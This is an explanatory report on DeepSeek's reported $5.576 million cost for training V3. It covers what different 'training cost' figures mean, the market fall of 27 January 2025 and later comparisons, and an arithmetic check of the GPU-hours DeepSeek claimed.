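# DeepSeek's $5.6 Million Training Cost and the January 2025 Market Fall

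## What did DeepSeek release, and what is a training cost?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In December 2024 the company reported that training its model V3 had cost $5.576 million, a small sum by the standards of the field. A month later, after DeepSeek released a second model, R1, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value in one day. The reported figure is for V3, not R1, and its meaning depends on which expenses it includes, because people use "training cost" for at least four different sums of money.

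### The company and its two models

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng and two former classmates from Zhejiang University founded in 2016 to trade shares by algorithm. Within a few years the fund had moved its trading to machine learning, which requires many chips. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that High-Flyer invested in 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of such chips. In 2023 the fund spun off its general AI research as DeepSeek, with Liang in charge, and funded it itself because outside investors showed little interest. The two firms still often shared staff and computing in early 2025, so their spending is hard to separate cleanly.

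DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on 26 December 2024. The model comes in two versions. V3-Base is the model as it stands after the main stage of training, and the version called simply V3 has had further training as a chat assistant. DeepSeek published the weights, which are the numbers inside a model that are set during training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found it comparable on standard tests to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading products of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

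R1, a reasoning model, followed on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which helps most in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced the previous September. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. According to *The DeepSeek Series*, a technical overview of the company's papers (Mohanty, 2025), R1 has exactly the same architecture as V3. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3-Base further in a different way.

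The famous $5.576 million figure is therefore for V3. DeepSeek published it in the V3 report, and for a month mostly specialists discussed it, until R1 brought public attention. DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 when it released the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated soon afterwards that the extra training had cost about $1 million. DeepSeek published its own figure of $294,000 only with a later, peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this comes on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

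### From raw text to a reasoning model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process of correction in which an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when the model makes mistakes, so that it does better. Developers train a model in stages that differ enormously in cost.

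The first stage is pre-training. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, which predicts each next token, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, which took more than 95% of the computing time that it reported for V3. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. DeepSeek then trained V3 briefly on longer passages so that it could handle documents of up to about 128,000 tokens.

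Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a fixed rule or a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

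Reasoning models lean heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek's researchers describe their procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base with no fine-tuning beforehand. For each question, the model generated 16 answers. A mathematical answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 if it did not, with a separate reward for laying out the response in the required format. The algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

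advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, leaving aside the format reward. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusts the parameters to make the right answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, so there is nothing to learn from. This is why the base model's quality matters so much, and why Epoch AI considered getting a good, cheap base model most of the difficulty in making R1.

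R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew steadily longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one chain of reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable worked examples at the start, a round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

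### Units and terms

Developers train models on graphics processors, or GPUs. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so 1,000 GPUs running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 (the standard AI chip of the time) with slower links between chips. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with American export rules.

An hour on a fast chip gets more done than an hour on a slow one, so researchers also count arithmetic operations. A FLOP is one such operation on decimal numbers. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections.

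No chip spends all its time on useful arithmetic, because it has to wait for data from its memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful training work. It links the two units:

GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip per hour × utilisation)

A developer who doubles utilisation halves the GPU-hours, and so the bill, without changing anything about the model.

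V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model to process each token, or piece of text. Most of V3's layers contain 256 specialised blocks, called experts. A routing mechanism picks 8 of them for each token, and one further block handles every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them (about 5.5%), called the active parameters. The amount of arithmetic in training depends on the active parameters, so the six-FLOP rule uses the 37 billion figure. The chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

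Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), which is usually stronger. It is a cheap way to pass on an ability, since the student gets finished answers to imitate. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. It had already used an internal model of the R1 series to improve the reasoning of V3's chat version. The GPU-hours used to train a student do not include the cost of the teacher.

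### Four sums that people call "training cost"

An invented company, Lantern, illustrates the difference. Lantern bought 1,000 AI chips for $40,000 each, including servers and cabling. It pays each of its 50 employees $400,000 a year and spends another $10 million a year on electricity, data and premises. It works on a single model for its whole first year. The final training run, which produces the released model, uses all 1,000 chips for 100 days. For the other 265 days, Lantern uses the chips for experiments, failed runs and generating training data. Renting the same chips from a cloud company would cost $2 per chip per hour.

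| What "training cost" means | How Lantern works it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rental value of the final training run | 2.4 million GPU-hours × $2 | $4.8 million |
| Rental value of all research compute | 8.76 million GPU-hours × $2 | $17.5 million |
| Purchase price of the hardware | 1,000 chips × $40,000 | $40 million |
| The company's total spending | hardware, salaries, electricity, data and premises | $70 million |

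Lantern could truthfully put any of these figures in a press release. They don't add up to a total, because the rental values and the purchase price are different ways of counting the cost of the same chips.

DeepSeek's $5.576 million is a rental value for the final training run. Outsiders can calculate this value for any model once they know the GPU-hours, and it is roughly what a competitor with the finished recipe would pay to repeat the run. But the hourly price is a convention, since a company that owns its chips pays no rent. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) preferred to measure a run's cost by the value its hardware loses during the run. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better ones come out. By their formula, Lantern's final run would cost about $3.5 million before electricity instead of $4.8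 million. Across the models they studied, costs based on cloud prices were on average about twice as high as those based on lost hardware value.

Research compute is all the computing that a developer uses for research and development, including final training runs. It is much harder to estimate from outside because companies rarely publish it. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing four well-known models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, took between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as the final run alone. The wide range reflects how little was known. They also estimated that research staff, whose pay a count of GPU-hours would not include, made up between 29% and 49% of the total cost of developing these models, counting shares as pay.

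The purchase price of the hardware is capital expenditure, money that a company spends on lasting equipment. A newcomer has to raise this money before starting. The price can be far higher than the cost of any single run, since the same chips go on to train other models and serve customers. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final run cost $40 million in lost hardware value and energy, and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, 20 times as much.

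Total spending is the broadest figure and the vaguest, because it depends on which years you include and how you count a computer that the company shares with, say, a hedge fund. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broad figure when it says that the data, labour and computing for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing that sum with the rental value of one run would mix two different quantities.

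### Why a cheap model might be a sign of progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It comes from better methods and, unless the measurement excludes it, better data. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 8 million GPU-hours today would take 2 million on the same chips in a year and 500,000 the year after. They add that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the rate may be closer to tenfold.

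If two models score about the same on the same tests but the newer one needed much less computing, one can infer that its developer knew something about training that the older one's developer did not know or did not use. Observers drew this inference about V3 from the start. On the day of the announcement, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared its 2.8 million GPU-hours with the 30.8 million, about 11 times as many, that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, which he thought V3 probably surpassed. The programmer Simon Willison took the figures to mean that one could now train a 2024 frontier model for less than $6 million.

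A training run can become cheaper without algorithmic progress, defined here as a fall in the computation needed for a given capability. The cost of a run is the number of GPU-hours times the price per GPU-hour, and the number of GPU-hours depends on the FLOP, the speed of the chips and their utilisation. Lower rental prices, faster chips and better utilisation all reduce the cost without reducing the FLOP required. Distillation complicates the inference further, because a model that learned from a stronger one may need little computation of its own.

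Catch-up progress is the fall in the cost of reaching a capability that someone else has already reached. It can be fast even while the best available capability improves slowly, or costs more each year to improve, because followers know that the capability is possible and often know roughly how to reach it. Many people compared V3 to GPT-4o, which had been on the market since May 2024.

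## What happened in the markets on 27 January 2025?

DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell. For most of that month, the market showed little sign of a reaction. Hansen and Alpert (2025) reported in *AI Stock Rout*, for the investment research firm Morningstar, that other large chipmakers had traded roughly flat. Nvidia's shares had risen about 6%, from about $134 at the start of 2025 to $142.62 at the close on Friday 24 January. The starting price is calculated from the share price and year-to-date loss in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025), published by the news agency Reuters.

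### The week before the fall

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, when American stock markets were closed for a public holiday. AI shares rose when the markets reopened on Tuesday. Donald Trump, who had taken office on Monday, announced a private venture called Stargate that was to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure, and by Wednesday AI-related shares had rallied sharply. Investors were still rewarding plans to buy more computing on Friday, the fourth trading day after R1's release. Meta announced that day that it would raise its capital expenditure on AI by about half, to as much as $65 billion, and its shares reached a record high.

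Over the weekend, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, dates this to Sunday 26 January. That day, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the US government in 1957.

The selling began on Monday morning in Asia, where SoftBank, one of Stargate's main backers, lost 8.3%. It spread to Europe before New York opened, and ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, lost about 7%.

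### The losses

Nvidia fell by $24.20 to $118.42, just under 17%. Reports of what this did to the company's market value range from $589 billion to $594 billion. The likeliest reason for the spread is the number of shares that each source used, since the sum is simple:

loss in market value = fall in share price × number of shares

NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2024), a quarterly filing, lists 24.49 billion shares in November 2024. Multiplying that by the $24.20 fall in the share price gives a loss of $592.7 billion, which matches the $593 billion that Reuters reported. Bloomberg's figure of $589 billion, in The Edge Singapore's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*, implies about 24.34 billion shares. *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* (Athrappully, 2025) gives the highest figure, $593.7 billion. These estimates differ by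 less than 1%, and all are more than twice the previous record one-day loss of about $279 billion, which Nvidia set in September 2024.

Other companies that sell to AI data centres did as badly or worse. These are the closing figures from Reuters, Bloomberg and Morningstar:

| Company or index | What it is | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | data-centre equipment | −29.9% |
| Vistra | electricity | −28.3% |
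| GE Vernova | power equipment | −21.5% |
| Constellation Energy | electricity, largely nuclear | −20.8% |
| Marvell | chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | cloud computing, Stargate backer | −13.8% |
| NRG Energy | electricity | −13.2% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | chip companies | −9.2% |
| Nasdaq Composite | mostly technology companies | −3.1% |
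| S&P 500 | 500 large American companies | −1.5% |

Chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI lost a combined total of more than $1 trillion, according to The Express Tribune's *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025).

The fall was very uneven. Apple gained 3.3%, and large "value" companies, whose shares are cheap relative to their profits or assets, gained 1.69% as a group. Hansen and Alpert found that even among electricity companies, conventional utilities such as Southern and Duke Energy rose, while Vistra and Constellation, which investors had bought up in 2024 as suppliers to data centres, fell sharply. Investors were selling shares they had bought in the expectation that AI would need ever more chips and power, and some of the money apparently went into other shares.

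### What people said about the cost that day

News reports included the cost figure from the start. The news agency AFP wrote in Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) that DeepSeek said it had spent "only $5.6 million developing its model", and called the sum "peanuts" beside the billions that American companies had put into AI. McKenna (2025) wrote in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* that the model was developed in two months for under $6 million, about 3% to 5% of the reported cost of OpenAI's o1. Both accounts treated the rental value of V3's final training run as the cost of developing a model, and McKenna's comparison with o1 applied the figure to R1. Carew and colleagues described the sum as spending on training and attributed it to the V3 paper.

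Traders concluded that AI might need less hardware. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek's success "could mean less demand for chips", and less need for power plants and large data centres. David Morrison, an analyst at the broker Trade Nation, thought investors had been "forced to reconsider the outlook for capital expenditure". Dan Romanoff of Morningstar pointed to "materially lower training costs".

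Some analysts disagreed that day. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities called the fall a chance to buy. Brian Colello, also of Morningstar, kept his fair value estimate for Nvidia at $130 a share because demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. The shares had been about 10% above that estimate on Friday and were about 9% below it on Monday night.

But the training cost was only one of the claims circulating. Reuters also repeated DeepSeek's statement that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, depending on the task. Morningstar's account began with R1's ability to do advanced work without the most advanced chips. An investor who believed any one of these claims had a reason to expect Nvidia to sell fewer chips, or cheaper ones, and we can't tell from one day's share prices how much each claim contributed to the fall.

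### What an event study can measure

Economists test the effect of news on share prices with a method called an event study. The researcher first chooses an event window, the days in which the news should have moved the price. The next step is to estimate the expected return, meaning the gain or loss that the share would probably have made in those days without the news. One simple way is to look at how far the share has usually moved when the whole market moved. The abnormal return is what remains:

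abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If the window covers several days, the researcher adds up the daily abnormal returns and checks whether the total is larger than the share's ordinary price movements would produce.

Suppose that Nvidia usually moved by 2% whenever the S&P 500 moved by 1%. The index fell 1.5% on 27 January, so Nvidia's expected return was −3%. It fell 17%, so its abnormal return was about −14%. This probably understates the shock, because Nvidia is so large that its own fall pulled the index down, and the calculation treats that part as a market-wide move. A 17% fall would be abnormal under any reasonable choice of expected return.

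An abnormal return of that size means that something happened to Nvidia in particular, but it does not identify the cause. To link the return to a piece of news, researchers check that the price moved just after the news came out and that no other important news arrived in the window. The timing fits poorly here because, if traders act promptly on public information, Friday's price already reflected the month-old cost figure and the week-old model.

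The researcher can try to allow for the delay by lengthening the window, but starting it on 21 January would include the Stargate rally and Meta's spending plan, which were good news for chipmakers. A window of Monday alone avoids this, but one would choose it only after seeing that prices fell that day, and it has other news too. On Sunday Trump had threatened Colombia with a 25% tariff. A decision on American interest rates and quarterly results from Meta and Microsoft were due that week. Daily Sabah's *Global selloff sheds $600B off Nvidia's value as DeepSeek jolts AI sector* adds that investors had crowded into the same few shares and that Nvidia had been trading at nearly 60 times its earnings.

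Tariffs and interest rates are poor explanations for a day on which Vistra lost 28% and Apple gained 3%. High share prices and crowded positions make the effect of the news harder to measure, because they could have turned moderately bad news into a very large loss.

### The delay in public attention

The simplest explanation for the week-long gap is that most people had not heard of R1 until the weekend. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) give some evidence for this in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*. They assembled 17 groups of users on the social network Bluesky, six connected with AI and eleven from academic disciplines, and searched their posts from 1 January to 1 March 2025 for DeepSeek's name.

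Posting about DeepSeek rose slightly soon after 20 January in the groups closest to AI practice, such as AI researchers and computer scientists. In groups further away, it stayed largely flat until Monday 27 January. Nearly all the groups with enough data to model reliably peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after the start of that Monday, but a group of pro-AI activists peaked after 2.9 days. The measure counts everyone who had posted about DeepSeek in the previous 24 hours, so in most groups the busiest 24 hours began on Monday and ended on Tuesday. Google searches in the United States followed a smoother pattern. Zhao found that they jumped when R1 came out, climbed through the week and peaked on 28 January.

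Bluesky posts may not reflect what fund managers were thinking, and the largest one-day loss in stock market history could also have prompted people to post about DeepSeek. The app reached the top of the store before New York opened on Monday, so at least some of the attention came before the fall. It is therefore plausible that the old cost figure was new to many investors, but it may have mattered much less to them than seeing a Chinese chatbot ranked above ChatGPT.

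### Companies that use AI gained

If investors had simply lost faith in AI, shares in companies that hoped to profit from using it should have fallen too. Zhao tested this in a preliminary draft of July 2025, with a full event study covering the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. The expected returns come from a standard model that allows for overall market movements and for differences between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

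The sample is 3,474 American companies, excluding AI developers and hardware makers. Zhao counted a company as highly exposed to generative AI if the subject came up at least once in its 2023 and 2024 earnings calls, and 733 companies qualified. Their shares returned about 1.2% more than the others over the window, after controls for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics. The excluded AI developers and hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

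Zhao found that the gap did not reverse over the following month and that it also appeared in a shorter window, from 24 to 28 January. It disappeared when Zhao moved the window to the days before R1's release, and when Zhao sorted companies by their mentions of tariffs instead of their mentions of AI. Still, companies in similar businesses tend to rise and fall together, so thousands of shares observed over the same six days provide less evidence than thousands of independent observations would.

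Zhao values the gain at about $200 billion by applying the 1.2% to the 733 companies' total value of $16.7 trillion. This estimate assumes that R1 did not affect the value of the less exposed companies, because the study measures only the difference between the two groups.

Investors seem to have seen R1 as good for AI's users and bad for its suppliers, as one would expect if they thought AI had become cheaper. They may not have been thinking of the training cost, though, since users have little reason to care what DeepSeek paid for its GPU-hours unless the saving lowers the price they pay. R1 was cheap to use, and a company that ran it on its own machines could keep confidential data in-house. Zhao found larger gains among companies that were short of money, for which price matters most, and among those with more secrets to protect, such as companies that spend heavily on research.

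### The comparison with Kimi K3

Eighteen months later, economists could compare R1 with another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Like R1, K3 came close to the best American models on standard tests, but it was not especially cheap. R1's price per token had been less than a tenth of o1's. K3 cost half as much per output token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used many tokens to reach an answer, so running a full set of benchmark tests cost only 29% less than with Sol.

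Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper from Italy's central bank, set the two market reactions side by side:

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
| Other news in the window | earnings season | earnings season, wider fall in chip shares, renewed fighting between the US and Iran |
| World shares | −0.9% | −1.7% |
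| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | not available | −1.8% |
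| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |

Taboga measured each change from the close on the first day of the window to the close on the last, so the January column covers only Monday's trading and the July column covers two days. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in July 2026, so Taboga used cryptocurrency-exchange futures on their expected share prices. Thin trading on those exchanges can make prices unreliable.

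The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount in January 2025 and July 2026. The January losses were mainly at companies that supply computing, while the worst losses in July were at Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that compete directly with Moonshot. Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 came out. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares barely fell.

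Taboga concludes that R1 was news about how much computing AI needs, whereas K3 was news that one more capable supplier had entered the market at the existing price. More generally, Taboga argues that open-weight models redistribute the industry's profits without eliminating them, and that companies with their own distribution, customer data and computing capacity are best protected. Usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, fits this. Between January 2025 and July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64% to 23% of its traffic, yet their use grew nearly fortyfold.

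These are raw price changes, with no expected return subtracted, and Taboga does not claim that either model caused them. Other news could have pushed prices up as well as down, so a model's effect could have been larger than the whole fall. Chip shares also fell substantially in July 2026, when nobody was claiming a cheap training run. Nvidia fell nearly twice as far as the chip index in January 2025 but less than the index in July 2026, which supports the view that cheapness mattered in January 2025. However, this compares only two events, and investors in 2026 had already lived through the DeepSeek episode.

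Shares do not usually fall like this when a new model is released. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measured each company's exposure to AI by how closely its share price followed growth in AI use on OpenRouter. Around releases by frontier developers, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days, or by 0.9% after adjustment for other influences on returns. The exposed group includes many retailers and differs greatly from a list of chipmakers, so the result is only loosely comparable with Nvidia's fall. Still, it suggests that investors generally welcome better models, so R1's capability alone is a weak explanation for January's losses.

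### Korean memory makers in September 2026

DeepSeek unsettled chip investors again in September 2026, on a much smaller scale. It released a model called V4.1-Flash and said it had reduced its models' need for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. This time the market reacted within days. On 11 September, shares in the two big South Korean memory makers fell, SK Hynix by 2.2% and Samsung by 3.5%, according to Taipei Times' *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts* (2026).

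The claim was also narrower than some investors may have assumed. 葉 (2026) explains in *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌* that DeepSeek had cut the key-value cache, which stores a running model's intermediate results for the text so far, to about a quarter of its previous size. Data centres also need memory for many other purposes. Investors were worried about rising American interest rates and oil prices on the same day, and Samsung and SK Hynix shares were still often moving by 5% or more in a single session, so it would be hard to distinguish either fall from ordinary Friday trading in an event study.

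## Where does the $5.6 million figure come from, and is it credible?

DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure in a table near the start of its V3 report. It multiplied the GPU-hours that each stage of training took by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Anyone can repeat the multiplication, but the hours are harder to check because DeepSeek is the only source for them. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, several prominent people said they didn't believe DeepSeek.

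### The calculation

| Stage | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer passages | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a pre-training rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Multiplying that rate by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the 2,664,000 GPU-hours listed for pre-training, so DeepSeek probably calculated the total from a typical training speed instead of adding up hours from a log.

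A log would also have included time lost to crashes and restarts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, gives utilisation as 21% while pre-training ran steadily, but 18% on average when the slow periods after restarts are included. If V3's run lost time at the same rate, its pre-training took about 3.1 million GPU-hours, which would add $0.9 million to the cost. The loss may well have been smaller, since DeepSeek described a very stable run in which it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

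Extending the model to longer passages took more than 4% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, though DeepSeek's settings imply that it used less than 1% as many tokens, about 126 billion. Each token in a long passage needs more arithmetic because the model compares it with the earlier tokens in that passage. Post-training would have occupied the whole cluster for under two and a half hours.

The dollar figures assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek wrote that it trained V3 on "our cluster" and did not report paying anyone that rate. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, priced a GPU at $10,000 a year, mostly its purchase cost, which comes to about $1.14 an hour. At that price, training V3 would have cost $3.2 million, and at $3 an hour it would have cost $8.4 million. Because the total depends on the assumed price, the number worth testing is the GPU-hours.

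Directly after giving the total, DeepSeek warned that the figure excluded the costs of "prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with and without a component to find out what it contributes. For example, DeepSeek trained two versions of a model with 229 billion parameters on 540 billion tokens each, one with an added component that predicts one token further ahead. That version scored 53.7% on a programming test, against 44.5% for the other, and DeepSeek used the component in V3. The $5.576 million excludes the GPU-hours for both trial runs, as well as other research that probably cost far more than the final run.

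In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered the final run a very useful measure of how efficiently a developer trains, but he called it "deceptive" to price a model by what it would cost to rent that run's GPUs at market rates.

### The charge of misreporting

On 27 January, McKenna (2025) collected different kinds of doubts about the figure in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*. Gavin Baker, an investor at the hedge fund Atreides Management, accepted that a company that had already done the research could complete a training run for $6 million. He objected to people quoting that sum as the price of R1, and pointed them to DeepSeek's own caveat.

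Others thought DeepSeek was hiding something. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't talk about because of American export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at the investment bank Baird, doubted that anyone could have built the model with H800s. In the remarks McKenna reported, none of them calculated how many GPU-hours V3 should have taken.

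Wang's claim is about how many chips DeepSeek had, and a company with 50,000 chips can still train a model on 2,048 of them. The claim may also have come from a mix-up. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, guessed the same day that Wang was relying on a post by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. Patel had written that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" GPUs, a generation of Nvidia chips that includes both the H100 and the H800.

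Even if DeepSeek had secretly used H100s, the run would have taken about the same number of GPU-hours. SemiAnalysis, quoted by Lambert, explains that the H800 has the same computing power as the H100. The H100's faster links would, if anything, have shortened the run. Thompson also found the engineering hard to explain unless DeepSeek was using H800s. The company had set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, which would have been a lot of trouble to take if its chips had fast links.

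American officials said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export controls began, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News that September. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Whether DeepSeek had H100s matters for export policy and for any estimate of what it spent on hardware, but it has little bearing on how long one training run took.

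### Checking the hours against the arithmetic

There is a way to test the hours that does not require trusting DeepSeek's clock. The six-FLOP rule gives the amount of arithmetic in pre-training:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's 2,664,000 GPU-hours correspond to about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Dividing the arithmetic by that time gives 343 trillion useful FLOP per second for each chip. Epoch AI assumed that the chip's peak speed was 1,500 trillion FLOP per second, so:

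utilisation = 343 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 23%

DeepSeek's reported hours imply a utilisation of 23%, which is unremarkable. If the company had reported far too few hours, the implied utilisation would be implausibly high. A figure of 70% or 80% would be very suspicious for a mixture-of-experts model, and anything above 100% would be physically impossible. Epoch AI concluded that DeepSeek's numbers were "if anything high" for this kind of model, and found no evidence that the company had underreported them.

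The percentage depends on which peak speed goes into the formula. A chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also sold chips in this family both as plug-in cards and faster modules.

| Assumed peak | FLOP per second | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic, faster module | 1,978 trillion | 17% |
| 8-bit arithmetic, plug-in card | 1,500 trillion | 23% |
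| 16-bit arithmetic, faster module | 989 trillion | 35% |

DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits but kept some sensitive steps at higher precision, so no row is exactly right. Epoch AI's 23% assumes, probably wrongly, that DeepSeek used plug-in cards. DeepSeek's engineers later published more detailed measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They report 385 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, or 38.9% of the 16-bit peak. These figures imply a peak of 989 trillion, which is the speed of the faster module. Measured against that module's 8-bit peak, V3's utilisation was about 17%.

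Their 385 trillion is higher than the 343 trillion above because they counted the comparisons between tokens, which the six-FLOP rule leaves out. Including these raises V3's compute from 222 billion FLOP per token to about 250 billion.

Other developers' results give a sense of what is normal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% of the 16-bit peak for models trained on 128 H100s. By the six-FLOP rule, Beam's developers reached the 21% mentioned earlier on much newer chips. V3's 35% on the same basis falls between the two.

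These results allow the cost to be estimated from the model and the data, without relying on DeepSeek's reported hours. V3's pre-training would have taken about 1.6 million GPU-hours at 56% utilisation, or 5.1 million at 18%, Beam's average with restarts. At $2 an hour, that is $3.3 million to $10.3 million. If the model size and the number of tokens are right, even a sceptic who supposes that DeepSeek reported only half its real hours would put the final run at not much more than $10 million.

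Thompson made a rougher version of this check on the day of the crash. He put the computation at 333 billion FLOP per token, 50% more than the six-FLOP rule gives, and the cluster's peak speed at 3.97 billion billion FLOP per second. At that speed, training would have taken about two weeks, compared with the 54 days DeepSeek reported. Thompson concluded that "the burden of proof is on the doubters".

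### Why the run took as long as it did

Epoch AI thought V3's cost was surprisingly high given how little arithmetic it needed, and attributed this to data traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs, so most tokens had to travel to other chips and back at nearly every layer.

The amount of data is easy to estimate. The model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, each taking up two bytes. It sends this list to 8 experts in each of 58 layers, for 14.8 trillion tokens:

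2 bytes × 7,168 × 8 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 10²⁰ bytes

If all the data had to cross the slower network between machines, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, the transfers would take more than 11 days. That counts only sending the data out while the model makes its predictions. The results also have to come back, and both transfers happen again when the algorithm works out its corrections. Epoch AI found that communication could easily have taken longer than the 54-day run. DeepSeek avoided this by keeping more of the traffic inside each machine and doing arithmetic while data was in transit, but the chips still did less than half the useful arithmetic they were capable of.

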